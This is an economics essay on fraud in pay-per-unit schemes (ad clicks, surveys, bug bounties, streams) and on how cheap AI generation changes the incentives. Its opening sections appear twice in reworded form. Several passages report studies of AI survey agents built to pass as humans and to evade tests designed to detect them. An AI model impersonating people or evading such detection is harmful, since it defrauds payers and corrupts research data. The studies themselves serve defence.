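# Paying per contribution when contributions cost almost nothing to generate

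## Payment by volume and the research on cheating it

Volume-based payment rises with the number of units. Advertisers pay for each click on an ad, research firms for each completed questionnaire, and software companies for each security flaw that an outsider reports to them. Music services divide their revenue according to plays. Factory piece rates and per-word fees for freelance writers work the same way and are much older. Through the internet, payers now buy units by the million from people they will never meet, and most of those units are worth too little for anyone to check closely.

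Such schemes invite cheating, and research on it developed around pay-per-click advertising in the 2000s. Until recently, a cheat needed money or at least a minute of somebody's time for each unit. Software that writes fluent text, composes music and operates a web browser has reduced both to almost nothing for many kinds of unit.

The contributor supplies the units and earns the money. The payer, such as an advertiser or a software company, provides the money. Usually an intermediary firm counts the units and in most cases keeps a share. A false contribution is a unit that enters the count, or that someone submits for payment, although it lacks the value the payer meant to buy. Because the definition depends on value rather than method, a bug report that a language model wrote is genuine if the bug is real. Human activity can also be false, as when someone clicks on an ad for a product that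 doesn't interest them.

### Why payers count

Counting things costs much less than judging their value. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, built a theory of commercial practice on this difference, and his first example is an orange. Weighing one costs almost nothing, yet "what is weighed is seldom what is truly valued", because the buyer wants juice and the skin hides it. The grower knows more about the juice than the buyer does and may profit from the buyer's ignorance. Similarly, a server records a click at almost no cost, but the potential buyer the advertiser wants shows up later or not at all.

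Checking a sample protects the buyer only to the extent that the seller can't predict what the buyer will examine. Barzel points out that a buyer who tests a short piece of rope gives the maker a reason to strengthen just the exposed end.

When output is hard to judge, Barzel expects firms to hire people, supervise them, and pay for their input, usually their hours. A company buying clicks or survey answers from strangers mostly cannot do this, because it cannot watch them work and has little idea how long they spent. Instead, it pays by the number of clicks or answers, which it can count.

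### Volume against quality

The standard account of how workers respond to payment by volume comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The worker has several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. In the simplest version, the worker divides effort between volume, v, and quality, q, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured volume. The worker adds volume until α no longer justifies the effort of producing more. Quality earns nothing extra, so the worker supplies only as much as he or she would give willingly. If working faster makes care more tiring, raising α increases volume but lowers quality.

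When the count itself is exact, the best rate for the two parties together is

α = B_v − B_q × (C_vq / C_qq)

Here B_v and B_q are the values to the employer of slightly more volume and slightly more quality. The ratio in brackets, which comes from the worker's cost function, is the quality effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of volume effort. The right rate is therefore the value of the extra volume minus the value of the quality that goes missing. If the second term is as large as the first, the employer should pay nothing for volume, however accurate the count. (Errors in the count lower a positive rate further, if the worker dislikes risk.)

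Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job that is worthless without its unmeasured part, where the worker can move attention freely between the measured and unmeasured parts. They prove that the best contract of this kind is then a fixed wage. Any positive rate on volume draws all the worker's attention to volume, whereas a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either part and will follow instructions. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for employees but less so for people using anonymous accounts on a survey site.

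The same paper explains payment by the unit partly through ownership. An independent contractor keeps the long-run value of whatever he or she builds up, and so has a reason to look after it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this helps explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. One can read the freelancer's reputation as the asset here. But an online account that anybody can open in two minutes is worth little, and a contributor with fifty of them can lose a few without much harm. Much online payment by volume therefore gives contributors a contractor's strong incentive to produce, with very little of the long-term stake that normally restrains a contractor.

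The research so far concerns honest workers who cut corners. In fraud, the contributor produces the count without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom address this in a footnote, where they say that if an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the best contract balances that waste against the incentive for real work. A simple example shows how the best rate depends on the cost of faking. Suppose h units of honest work cost the contributor ch²/2 and f units of faked volume cost kf²/2. Each honest unit is worth 1 to the payer, each faked unit is worth nothing, and the payer cannot tell them apart. At a rate α the contributor supplies α/c honest units and α/k faked ones, and the rate that maximizes the two parties' combined gain is k/(k + c). If faking costs as much as working, the best rate is half the value of an honest unit. If faking costs a ninth as much, the best rate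 is a tenth of that value, and as k approaches zero, so does the rate. A payer who wants to keep paying by the unit therefore has to find a way to make faking more costly.

There is some evidence that paying for volume lowers quality, but it is patchy. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment with 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. Some received a bonus for volume worth roughly 40% of base salary. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and noted who had made it, which management did not do. Under the bonus, hourly output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The effect was concentrated among workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates, who were presumably close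 to their limit before the bonus, produced only 3.7% more, and their defects did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

By contrast, Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) found in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that workers on a piece rate made fewer mistakes than workers paid only by the hour, and worked about as fast. The researchers hired temporary workers for a two-day job preparing fundraising letters, and paid one group $9 an hour and the other $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. In their explanation, the workers did not know how well the employer could spot bad envelopes, but assumed that an employer who bothered to count them was probably good at it, so they were more careful.

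I find no contradiction here, and the difference is useful.

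## Payment by volume and the research on cheating it

Volume-based payment rises with the number of units. Advertisers pay for each click on an ad, research firms for each completed questionnaire, and software companies for each security flaw that an outsider reports to them. Music services divide their revenue according to plays. Factory piece rates and per-word fees for freelance writers work the same way and are much older. Through the internet, payers now buy millions of units from people they will never meet, and most of those units are worth too little for anyone to check closely.

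Paying by volume encourages cheating, and research on such cheating developed around pay-per-click advertising in the 2000s. Until recently, a cheat had to spend some money or a little of somebody's time on each unit. Software that writes fluent text, composes music and operates a web browser can now produce many kinds of unit with almost no money or human time.

In this report, the contributor supplies the units and earns the money, and the payer, such as an advertiser or a software company, provides the money. Often an intermediary firm counts the units and usually keeps a share of the payment. A false contribution is a unit that is counted or submitted for payment but lacks the value the payer meant to buy. How the unit was produced doesn't matter, so a bug report written by a language model is genuine if the bug is real, and a person's click is false if that person has no interest in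 the product.

### Why payers count

Counting things costs much less than judging their value. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, used this difference to explain commercial practices, and his first example is an orange. Weighing one costs almost nothing, yet "what is weighed is seldom what is truly valued", because the buyer wants juice and the skin hides it. The grower knows more about the juice than the buyer does and may profit from the buyer's ignorance. Similarly, a server records a click at almost no cost, but the potential buyer the advertiser wants shows up later or not at all.

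Checking a sample protects the buyer only if the seller cannot predict what the buyer will examine. Barzel points out that a buyer who tests a short piece of rope gives the maker a reason to strengthen just the exposed end.

Barzel expects that when output is hard to judge, firms will hire people, supervise them and pay for their input. A company buying clicks or survey answers from strangers can rarely do this, because it cannot watch them work and has little idea how long they spent. It pays by the number of clicks or answers instead.

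### Volume against quality

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of the consequences. It models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version, the worker divides effort between volume and quality, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured volume. The worker increases volume until the effort of producing another unit is no longer worth α. Quality earns nothing extra, so the worker provides only as much as they would without being paid for it. If working faster makes care more tiring, raising α increases volume and lowers quality.

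When the count itself is exact, the best rate for the two parties together is

α = B_v − B_q × (C_vq / C_qq)

B_v is the value to the employer of slightly more volume effort, and B_q is the value of slightly more quality effort. The ratio in brackets, which comes from the worker's cost function, is the quality effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of volume effort. The right rate is therefore the value of the extra volume minus the value of the lost quality. If the second term is as large as the first, the employer should pay nothing for volume, even if it can be counted accurately.

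Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract of this kind is a fixed wage if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part and the worker can move attention freely between that part and the measured one. Any positive rate on volume draws all the worker's attention to volume, whereas a worker on a fixed wage has no reason to prefer either part and will follow instructions. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for employees but less so for anonymous users of a survey site.

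The same paper offers ownership as part of the reason anyone pays by the unit. An independent contractor keeps the long-run value of whatever he or she builds up, and so has a private reason to look after it. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this helps explain why a publication might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. Here the asset can be read as the freelancer's reputation. An online account that anybody can open in two minutes has little value, and a contributor with fifty of them loses little if a few are closed. Much online payment by volume thus gives contributors a contractor's strong incentive but little of the long-run stake that normally restrains a contractor.

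All this concerns honest workers who cut corners, whereas a fraudulent contributor produces the count without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom address fraud in a footnote, where they say that if an agent can waste resources on manipulating the measure, the best contract balances that waste against the incentive for real work.

A simple model shows how strongly the best rate of pay depends on the cost of faking. In it, an amount h of honest work costs the contributor ch²/2, and an amount f of faked volume costs kf²/2. Each honest unit is worth 1 to the payer and each faked unit is worth nothing, but the payer cannot tell them apart. At a rate α per unit, the contributor supplies α/c honest units and α/k faked ones, and the rate that maximizes the two parties' combined gain is k/(k + c). If faking costs as much as working (k = c), the best rate is half the value of an honest unit. If k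 is a ninth of c, the best rate falls to a tenth of that value, and as k approaches zero, so does the rate. A payer who wants to keep paying by the unit therefore has to make faking more expensive.

There is evidence of a trade-off between volume and quality, but it is patchy. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in five factories in Fujian, China, with 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. In some periods the workers could earn a bonus for volume worth roughly 40% of base salary. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded who had made it, which management did not do. Under the bonus, hourly output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Most of the effect came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece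 rates produced only 3.7% more, with no statistically significant rise in defects. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already near their limit.

An earlier experiment points the other way. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, hired temporary workers for a two-day job preparing fundraising letters. One group earned $9 an hour, the other $8 an hour plus 20 cents an envelope. The piece-rate group worked about as fast as the hourly group and did better work. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues argue that the workers did not know how well their employer could spot bad envelopes. They assumed that an employer who counted envelopes was probably also good at spotting bad ones, so they worked more carefully.

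The two results are compatible if the trade-off depends on what contributors believe about the checks. That is not very reassuring for online schemes, because a contributor who submits thousands of units can see which ones earn money, while a temporary worker on a two-day job has little chance to find out how closely the work is checked.

### One click, from advertiser to website

Pay-per-click advertising shows the roles most clearly. Wilbur and Zhu describe how it works in *Click Fraud*, a working paper from the late 2000s. Suppose a shoe shop bids on the phrase "running shoes" and sets a maximum budget. The search engine may show the shop's ad beside its own search results or on another firm's website about running. When a reader of that website clicks the ad, they land on the shop's page and the search engine charges the shop. In the simplest form of the auction, the shop pays the next-highest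 bidder's offer, say one dollar.

On Google's network, AdSense, about 68 cents of that dollar reaches the website. Google's buying service keeps 15 cents on average, and AdSense then keeps a fifth of the remaining 85, or 17 cents (Taylor, 2023, *Updates to how publishers monetize with AdSense*). The shop is the payer, Google the intermediary and the website the contributor. The reader who clicks earns nothing and has no contract with any of them.

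If the website's owner, or a program the owner runs, clicks the ad and Google does not catch it, the shop still pays its dollar, and Google and the website still take their shares. This is called inflationary click fraud, in which a website produces clicks on the ads it hosts to raise its own income. Wilbur and Zhu distinguish it from competitive click fraud, in which a rival shop clicks the ad to use up the advertiser's budget. They cite a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies in which 78% of those reporting the type of fraud they had suffered named the inflationary kind and 53% the competitive kind. Inflationary fraud is the relevant kind here because it is the only one in which a contributor cheats on volume-based payment.

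AdSense has changed how it pays websites since that research. In 2023 Taylor announced that it would move from paying mainly by the click to paying by the impression, meaning each time an ad appears, and Google's help page *AdSense revenue share* now describes payment on that basis. Many advertisers still pay by the click, so Google converts their payments per click into payments per impression. Dishonest websites can still gain by inflating a count, but they now have a more direct reason to fake views than clicks.

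Click farms and bought reviews differ from this in who pays whom. A click farm sells clicks, likes, follows or plays made by hired people or controlled devices. Its customer is often a contributor, such as a musician who wants a higher play count, so the farm is the cheat's supplier and not part of the payment chain. A bought review is a product review that someone writes in return for money, a refund or a free product and presents as independent. The merchant gets what it paid for, and the review misleads shoppers who trust it but had no part in the deal.

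### Cheap false units and cheap genuine ones

Software that lowers the cost of producing contributions can create two problems, which people tend to confuse. The first is fraud, because false contributions become cheaper to produce. The second is a problem of price and capacity, because genuine contributions may also become cheaper to produce, and the payer then receives more of them than it planned to pay for or handle.

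Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, received both more invalid reports and more valid ones in 2026. Google stopped accepting reports on its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). The Internet Bug Bounty paused in March for a different reason. HackerOne, the platform that hosts it, wrote that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and across more software, and pointed to the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them. In *Raising the bar*, the code-hosting company GitHub describes more legitimate reports alongside a sharp increase in ones that demonstrate no real security impact.

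A useful first measure is the valid rate, the share of submitted contributions that are real. When volume rises, a falling valid rate suggests the fraud problem, while a steady one suggests the capacity problem. By April 2026, for example, the open-source project curl was receiving reports at about twice its 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them were confirmed. *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) puts that share at or above the level before AI tools. At a constant valid rate, doubling the reports doubles both the real flaws to fix and the mistaken reports to read. The rate is only a rough guide because an honest researcher can be wrong.

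False units and floods of genuine units need different remedies, and each remedy can do damage when applied to the wrong problem. To deter false units, the payer can make faking more expensive or less likely to earn money by checking the work, checking the person, or controlling when it pays. These measures don't help much with a flood of genuine units, because there is little fraud to catch and a stricter filter will mostly reject honest work. The payer can instead lower the price, cap the number of units it buys, or move money to whatever has become scarce, such as the labour of fixing what others find. Lowering the price does little to stop fraud, since it hardly affects someone whose units cost a fraction of a cent, and it may drive away the person who spends a day on each.

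The practical question for anyone who pays by volume is how much cheating to expect at a given price and a given cost of faking. It is less clear who bears the losses, because payers can lower their offers and intermediaries can pass losses along. It is also unclear why the firms best placed to stop the fraud so often tolerate it. Wilbur and Zhu observe that a search engine earns money on every false click it misses. But Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, conclude from their model that better filtering benefits search engines, websites and advertisers alike, which makes the tolerance harder to explain. Payers who decide to act need to know which checks and payment terms have kept false contributions out without driving honest contributors away.

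## What a false contribution earns and what it costs to make

How much cheating a payer should expect depends on what one more false unit earns and what it costs. Wilbur and Zhu work this out for inflationary click fraud. A website earns w for each click on the ads it hosts. Its visitors make n real clicks, and the website adds r false ones at a total cost of c(r), so its profit is

w(n + r) − c(r)

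Another false click pays as long as it costs less than w. The website therefore carries on until

c′(r) = w

where c′(r) is the cost of one more false click once it has made r of them. This cost has to rise with r, or the website would never stop. Wilbur and Zhu assume that it rises because a larger number of false clicks makes the search engine more likely to notice, and the engine can then expel the website from its network or sue it. In their model, then, the limit on fraud comes from the risk of punishment and has little to do with the labour of clicking.

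The answer doesn't depend on n, the number of real clicks, so it implies that a busy website and an empty one would fake clicks equally often. The busy one would probably do so less often, because expulsion would also cost it its honest income, while an empty website that exists only to collect false clicks has none to lose. One could allow for this by giving the busy website a higher c.

### A worked example

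If faking r clicks costs c(r) = kr²/2, as in the earlier model, and the website is paid w per click, it makes r = w/k false clicks. At w = $0.10 and k = $0.0001, it makes 1,000, which bring in $100 and cost $50. If k falls tenfold, it makes 10,000, and its profit from faking rises from $50 to $500.

The ad network could respond by paying less per click, but the cut would have to be large. To bring false clicks back down to 1,000, it would need to pay one cent a click instead of ten. To bring the cheat's profit, w²/2k, back down to $50, it would need to pay about three cents. Honest websites would also get the lower rate.

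Cheaper clicking alone does not lower k. Suppose each false click takes a fixed amount of work, a, on top of the rising risk. The total cost is then ar + kr²/2, and the website makes (w − a)/k false clicks, or none if a is greater than w. If a person does the clicking for eight cents a time, the website in the example makes 200 false clicks. Software that clicks for free raises this to 1,000, but no further, because the risk of getting caught is the same as before. Free generation therefore makes the biggest difference to units that used to pay too little for anyone to fake by hand.

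Spreading the false units across accounts lowers k. Suppose the network judges each account separately, and the cheat makes 1,000 false clicks from each of ten accounts, at a cost of $50 per account. The total is $500, which is what 10,000 clicks from a single account would cost if k were a tenth as large.

AI song generators have made music streaming fraud harder to detect, according to McEvoy (2025) in *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*. Cheats used to upload a few tracks and have bots play them over and over, but millions of plays for an unknown song by an unknown artist are easy to spot. Now cheats can upload generated songs in huge numbers and play each one only a few thousand times. McEvoy's example is the North Carolina musician Michael Smith, who allegedly collected more than $10 million in royalties on hundreds of thousands of generated songs. Nobody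 needs to like these songs, because the cheat uses them to make each false play less conspicuous.

In the click example, each additional account yields a profit of $50, so a cheat who can spread the units across accounts gains by buying another at any price below that. An additional account is worth less if the network can tell that the accounts belong together, because each new one then adds to the risk for all the others.

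Kshetri (2010), in *The Economics of Click Fraud*, lists other deterrents to cheating, including fines, arrest, conviction and guilt, and counts enjoyment among the benefits. Software does not directly reduce any of these deterrents. But he notes that the rule of law is weak online, and a cheat who works under a false name from another country may reasonably expect to pay no fine.

### Submissions that somebody reviews

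A click counts unless a filter removes it. A bug report, by contrast, earns nothing until someone accepts it, so the sender has to weigh the chance of acceptance, p, and the reward, R, against the cost of the submission. It is worth sending if

p × R > c

A 1% chance of $500 makes any submission that costs less than $5 profitable on average. When reports took hours to write, very few people would have sent one with odds that low. If a program writes the report for ten cents, a chance of one in 5,000 is enough to cover the cost.

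The rule also gives the minimum acceptance chance that makes a submission worth sending, which is c/R. This minimum falls when writing gets cheaper or the reward rises. A company that doubles its bounty to attract better researchers therefore also halves the acceptance chance a bad report needs to be worth sending.

If a rejection costs the sender nothing, the rule doesn't limit the number of submissions. Someone who sends 1,000 different reports at ten cents each, each with a 1% chance of acceptance, spends $100 and can expect ten acceptances worth $5,000. The company has to read the other 990, but the sender doesn't count that expense.

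The sender may also misjudge p. Someone who cannot evaluate a generated report but finds it convincing might put its chances at 50% when they are close to zero. The reviewer can therefore receive the same worthless report from someone who isn't trying to cheat.

### When honest contributors leave

Honest contributors face the same inequality with very different numbers. A security researcher who values a day's work at $400 and has a 90% chance of earning a $500 reward for it expects $450, so the work is worth doing. If the company cuts the reward to $440, the expected reward falls to $396 and the researcher does something else that day. Someone whose reports cost ten cents each to make and have a 1% chance of a reward still expects $4.40 from each, so they keep sending them.

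Stricter review can have the same result. Suppose the company keeps the reward at $500 but adds a filter that cuts a false report's chance of being paid from 1% to 0.1%. By most standards this is a good filter, since it stops nine out of ten false reports that would have been paid. But it also rejects some honest reports, and the researcher's chance of being paid drops to 75%. The researcher now expects $375 and leaves. The cheat expects 50 cents from each false report, five times what it costs to make, and stays.

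Pay can fall simply because payers can't tell good units from bad. Kshetri connects click fraud with economist George Akerlof's "lemons problem", in which buyers who can't distinguish honest sellers from dishonest ones pay a price that suits only the dishonest. In a simple example, 100 honest contributors can each supply one unit worth $1 to the payer, at costs spread evenly from one cent to a dollar. The payer offers the average value of the units it receives. Without false units, it offers $1 and everyone takes part.

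Adding 20 false units that cost nothing to make lowers the average value to about 83 cents, so the 17 contributors with higher costs leave. Their departure lowers the average to about 81 cents, a few more leave, and the process settles at 80 cents with 80 honest contributors. With 50 false units, it settles at 50 cents with 50 honest contributors. With 100, honest contributors keep leaving until none remain, even though adding 100 false units to 100 real ones at first only halves the average.

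The one-for-one exchange results from the even spread of costs, and no real market is this regular. Payers can usually recognize some of the bad units, and some honest contributors will stay for reasons other than money, as many musicians presumably do. But the first to leave are always those with the highest costs, and where careful work takes longer, they will often be the most careful contributors.

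### What cheats still have to buy

A false contribution has a cost even when the text, images or code in it are free, because the cheat still needs whatever else the platform demands, which may be an account, a phone number, a device or a record of good behaviour. Cheats can buy most of these, and several groups of researchers have learned the prices by shopping for them.

Websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles of distorted letters, to tell people from programs, which puts a small price on each new account. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues studied services that solve these puzzles for a fee in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010). For about five months, they sent CAPTCHAs from popular websites to eight services, usually one every five minutes, and compared the answers. The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. All but one got 86 to 89% right, with median response times of 9 to 21 seconds.

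People did most of the CAPTCHA solving. In one arrangement that Motoyama and colleagues traced, the customer paid $2 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs and the worker received $1. Advertised wages fell from as high as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to about $1.50 by mid-2008 and $0.75 by 2010, with some workers earning $0.50. Over this period, employers turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam for workers.

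Two of the eight services closed during the study. They had charged $5 and $6.60, and Motoyama and colleagues suspect that cheaper competitors drove them out. But two others that charged $6 and $6.50 survived, apparently helped by being built into a popular spamming program.

People were also cheaper than software. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that if a program cost $10,000 to develop and solved 30% of CAPTCHAs, a service would have to use it more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than paying workers $0.50 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs solved. Websites could change their puzzles long before that. The owner of one service had tried such programs and called them "a big waste of time". A false contribution costs as much as the cheapest way to make it. For years that has often meant hiring a badly paid person, so AI lowers the cost only when it is cheaper than that person.

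A CAPTCHA that costs a tenth or a fifth of a cent to solve will stop only people who expect to earn less than that from the account.

#### Accounts

Accounts that someone else has already registered cost only a little more. Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013), in *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents. Sellers delivered 70% of the orders within a day, and their prices hardly changed during the study.

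Sellers charged more for accounts that had passed registration checks. Accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per 1,000 on average, 56% more than those without one. Phone verification made a larger difference. Sellers asked $0.45 to $1.50 for a phone-verified Facebook account and about $0.10 for one that wasn't. Thomas and colleagues only had permission to buy Twitter accounts, so they could not check whether the Facebook accounts were real.

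Some sellers advertised accounts that were months old. Platforms will close a new account on weak evidence but require stronger evidence to close an older one, which is more likely to belong to a real user. Age is thus a simple kind of reputation. Automation can't speed up aging, but a seller can register accounts and wait. The accounts that Thomas and colleagues bought had a median age of 31 days, and one seller's accounts had a median age of 323 days.

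With the researchers' help, Twitter then disabled 95% of the accounts that these sellers had registered, several million of them. Sellers did not noticeably raise their prices. But when the researchers bought accounts immediately afterwards, Twitter suspended 90% of them before anyone could use them. A buyer therefore needed about ten four-cent accounts to get one that worked, which raised the real price to about 40 cents. List prices can greatly understate the effect of enforcement.

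#### Phone numbers

Many platforms now text a code to every new user's phone, and sellers offer to receive the code on a number of their own. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks what this service costs. The researchers collect daily prices from four large sellers at a time. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the accompanying paper in *Science*.

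In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID to buy one. The worldwide average was about $0.08 for Meta and $0.12 for Amazon, compared with $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Those last two apps display an account's phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp.

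Cheap verifications often fail. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers cost little, but many platforms recognize and reject them. Numbers on physical SIM cards work better, but a seller needs large banks of phones to run them, so the cheat is paying for hardware that a language model can't generate.

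The seller can spread the cost of the hardware widely because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. According to the University of Cambridge, sellers recover the cost of the card from services in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and then profit from all the others. Text-message verification may therefore protect a small survey site less than the price of a SIM card suggests.

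Phone verification does not seem to have become much cheaper. In 2012 and 2013, Thomas and colleagues saw it advertised for between 10 and 25 cents, close to the recent American and British averages. The two studies followed different sellers, so the comparison is rough. Since then, the cost of writing a plausible comment or survey answer has fallen to almost nothing. The phone number now makes up a much larger share of the cost of a false contribution, although 26 cents is still very little next to the $50 an account earned in the click example.

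#### Finished clicks and likes

Customers who don't want to assemble the parts themselves can buy fake engagement from a click farm. The Cambridge researchers cite a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments for a typical social media post. A comment cost 450 times as much as a view. A comment requires an account and suitable text, which has since become almost free to generate.

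In *Paying for Likes?*, De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues (2014) tested farms that sell Facebook likes. They created 13 empty pages, each with a description asking people not to like it. They promoted five through Facebook's own ads and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from four farms. In the table, the cost per like is the price of the order divided by the number of likes that arrived.

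| Farm and target audience | Price of order | Likes delivered | Cost per like | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialFormula, worldwide | $14.99 | 984 | 1.5 cents | 11 |
| SocialFormula, US | $69.99 | 738 | 9.5 cents | 9 |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | $49.95 | 755 | 6.6 cents | 8 |
| AuthenticLikes, US | $59.95 | 1,038 | 5.8 cents | 36 |
| MammothSocials, worldwide | $20.00 | 0 | – | – |
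| MammothSocials, US | $95.00 | 317 | 30.0 cents | 9 |
| BoostLikes, worldwide | $70.00 | 0 | – | – |
| BoostLikes, US | $190.00 | 621 | 30.6 cents | 1 |

The farms took payment in advance, and two of them each failed to deliver one order and ignored the researchers' messages. SocialFormula filled its US order with mostly Turkish accounts. Eight Twitter account sellers tried to sell Thomas and colleagues the same accounts more than once. People who buy fraudulent goods can hardly complain to the authorities, and this unreliability is part of the cost of cheating. Counting the two failed orders, De Cristofaro and colleagues paid the farms about 13 cents for each like they received.

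BoostLikes, the most expensive farm, delivered its likes gradually over two weeks, whereas the others delivered theirs in bursts. Its accounts also had far more friends, with a median of 850 among those whose friend lists were public, against 155 at SocialFormula. De Cristofaro and colleagues think the accounts belonged either to real people or to very convincing fakes. Facebook closed only one of the 621 accounts. The higher price seems to have bought a lower risk of detection, though a single completed order is limited evidence.

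Getting likes through legitimate advertising could cost far more than buying fake ones. Facebook's ads for the US page had a budget of $90 and brought in 32 likes, so each like may have cost up to about $2.80.

### A program that takes surveys

Online surveys pay small sums for answers, which language models write very well. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to test how well it could pass for a paid respondent. One part of the program reads the survey page and enters answers chosen by the other part, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests). For each survey, the program receives an invented identity that includes age, education, income and home state, and it keeps a record of its earlier answers. It works from a single prompt of about 500 words, with instructions to answer as that person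 would but no guidance on particular questions.

Westwood ran each main experiment 300 times with a new identity each time. One used 20 attention checks, which researchers include to catch careless people and simple bots. The program made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Another question told humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. When he set tasks that are easy for a language model but very hard for most people, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, the program declined 97.7% of the time.

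Its answers were also consistent with one another. Invented people with higher incomes reported higher rents, and those over 65 spent no time at children's sports events because their children had grown up. It was less convincing on state capitals, where it got about three-quarters right, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

He estimates that completing a typical survey costs about five cents. A standard survey pays $1.50, which leaves $1.45, or about 97% of the payment. By the rule for reviewed submissions, the program is worth running if the chance of payment is greater than one in thirty.

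Westwood tested the quality of the answers but did not try to earn money on a real survey panel. To save time, he generated the answers for most of the tests without the part of the program that imitates a person using a web page, and he did not compare them directly with a large human sample. The five cents covers only the language model. A cheat would also need an account, and the panel would have to invite it to take part. If a phone number were the only obstacle, faking surveys would be very profitable, because an American phone verification costs 26 cents and would still leave $1.19 from the first survey and more from later ones.

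Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found a very different cost in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They wrote a survey with 12 tests for AI and gave it to 211 people in person, to various AI agents and to respondents on seven online platforms. Independent experts also built agents to get through it undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers did not know what the survey contained. A seventh designer, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, built an agent that evaded every test except one, which it did not attempt for legal reasons. But that agent cost $6.23 per survey, when the survey paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for people.

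The tests caught the cheap agents, and the one that passed lost more than $5 each time. Westwood's five cents buys plausible answers, while the $6.23 buys answers that also pass a demanding set of tests. That is about 125 times as much, which gives some idea of how much good checks can add to the cost of faking. The protection may not last, because such an agent would break even at the same pay if it became a little more than six times cheaper to run, not counting the cost of an account. The result also depends on keeping the tests secret.

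The five most effective tests for AI respondents flagged 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics's panel and 41% in a sample from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They also flagged 2.4% of the people who took the survey in person, and some of the flagged online respondents were probably humans who pasted text or looked up answers. If producing answers were the only cost, AI respondents should appear on every platform that pays similar rates. Zhang and colleagues report that the platforms where few respondents were flagged enrol people in ways that seem to prevent anyone from running many agents at once. This suggests that getting accounts is the main obstacle, although the platforms differ in other ways too.

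Others think the danger from AI agents gets too much attention. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates his case and conflates separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet". Two of the study's authors also work for Prolific, but an outside specialist, Natalia Pinzón, called the work rigorous. She considers organized fraud by humans, some of whom use language models, a broader problem.

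The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by the psychologist Litman, who found online groups that swap advice on getting into paid surveys and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker accounts for sale. He concluded that many apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and want the money. They can now use a language model to write their answers. Someone working at the speed of Zhang and colleagues' human respondents would earn about $7 an hour from surveys that pay $1, which is an attractive wage in many countries. The agent that escaped detection would have lost money on such a survey.

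## Who pays for false clicks and false plays

When a cheat collects money for a false click or play, the person who loses money is often not the payer. Who loses depends largely on how the scheme sets its price. Advertisers bid for clicks, so they can offer less if they expect some to be false. Music streaming services divide a share of their revenue among musicians according to plays, and nobody bids for a play.

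### Known fraud in an ad auction

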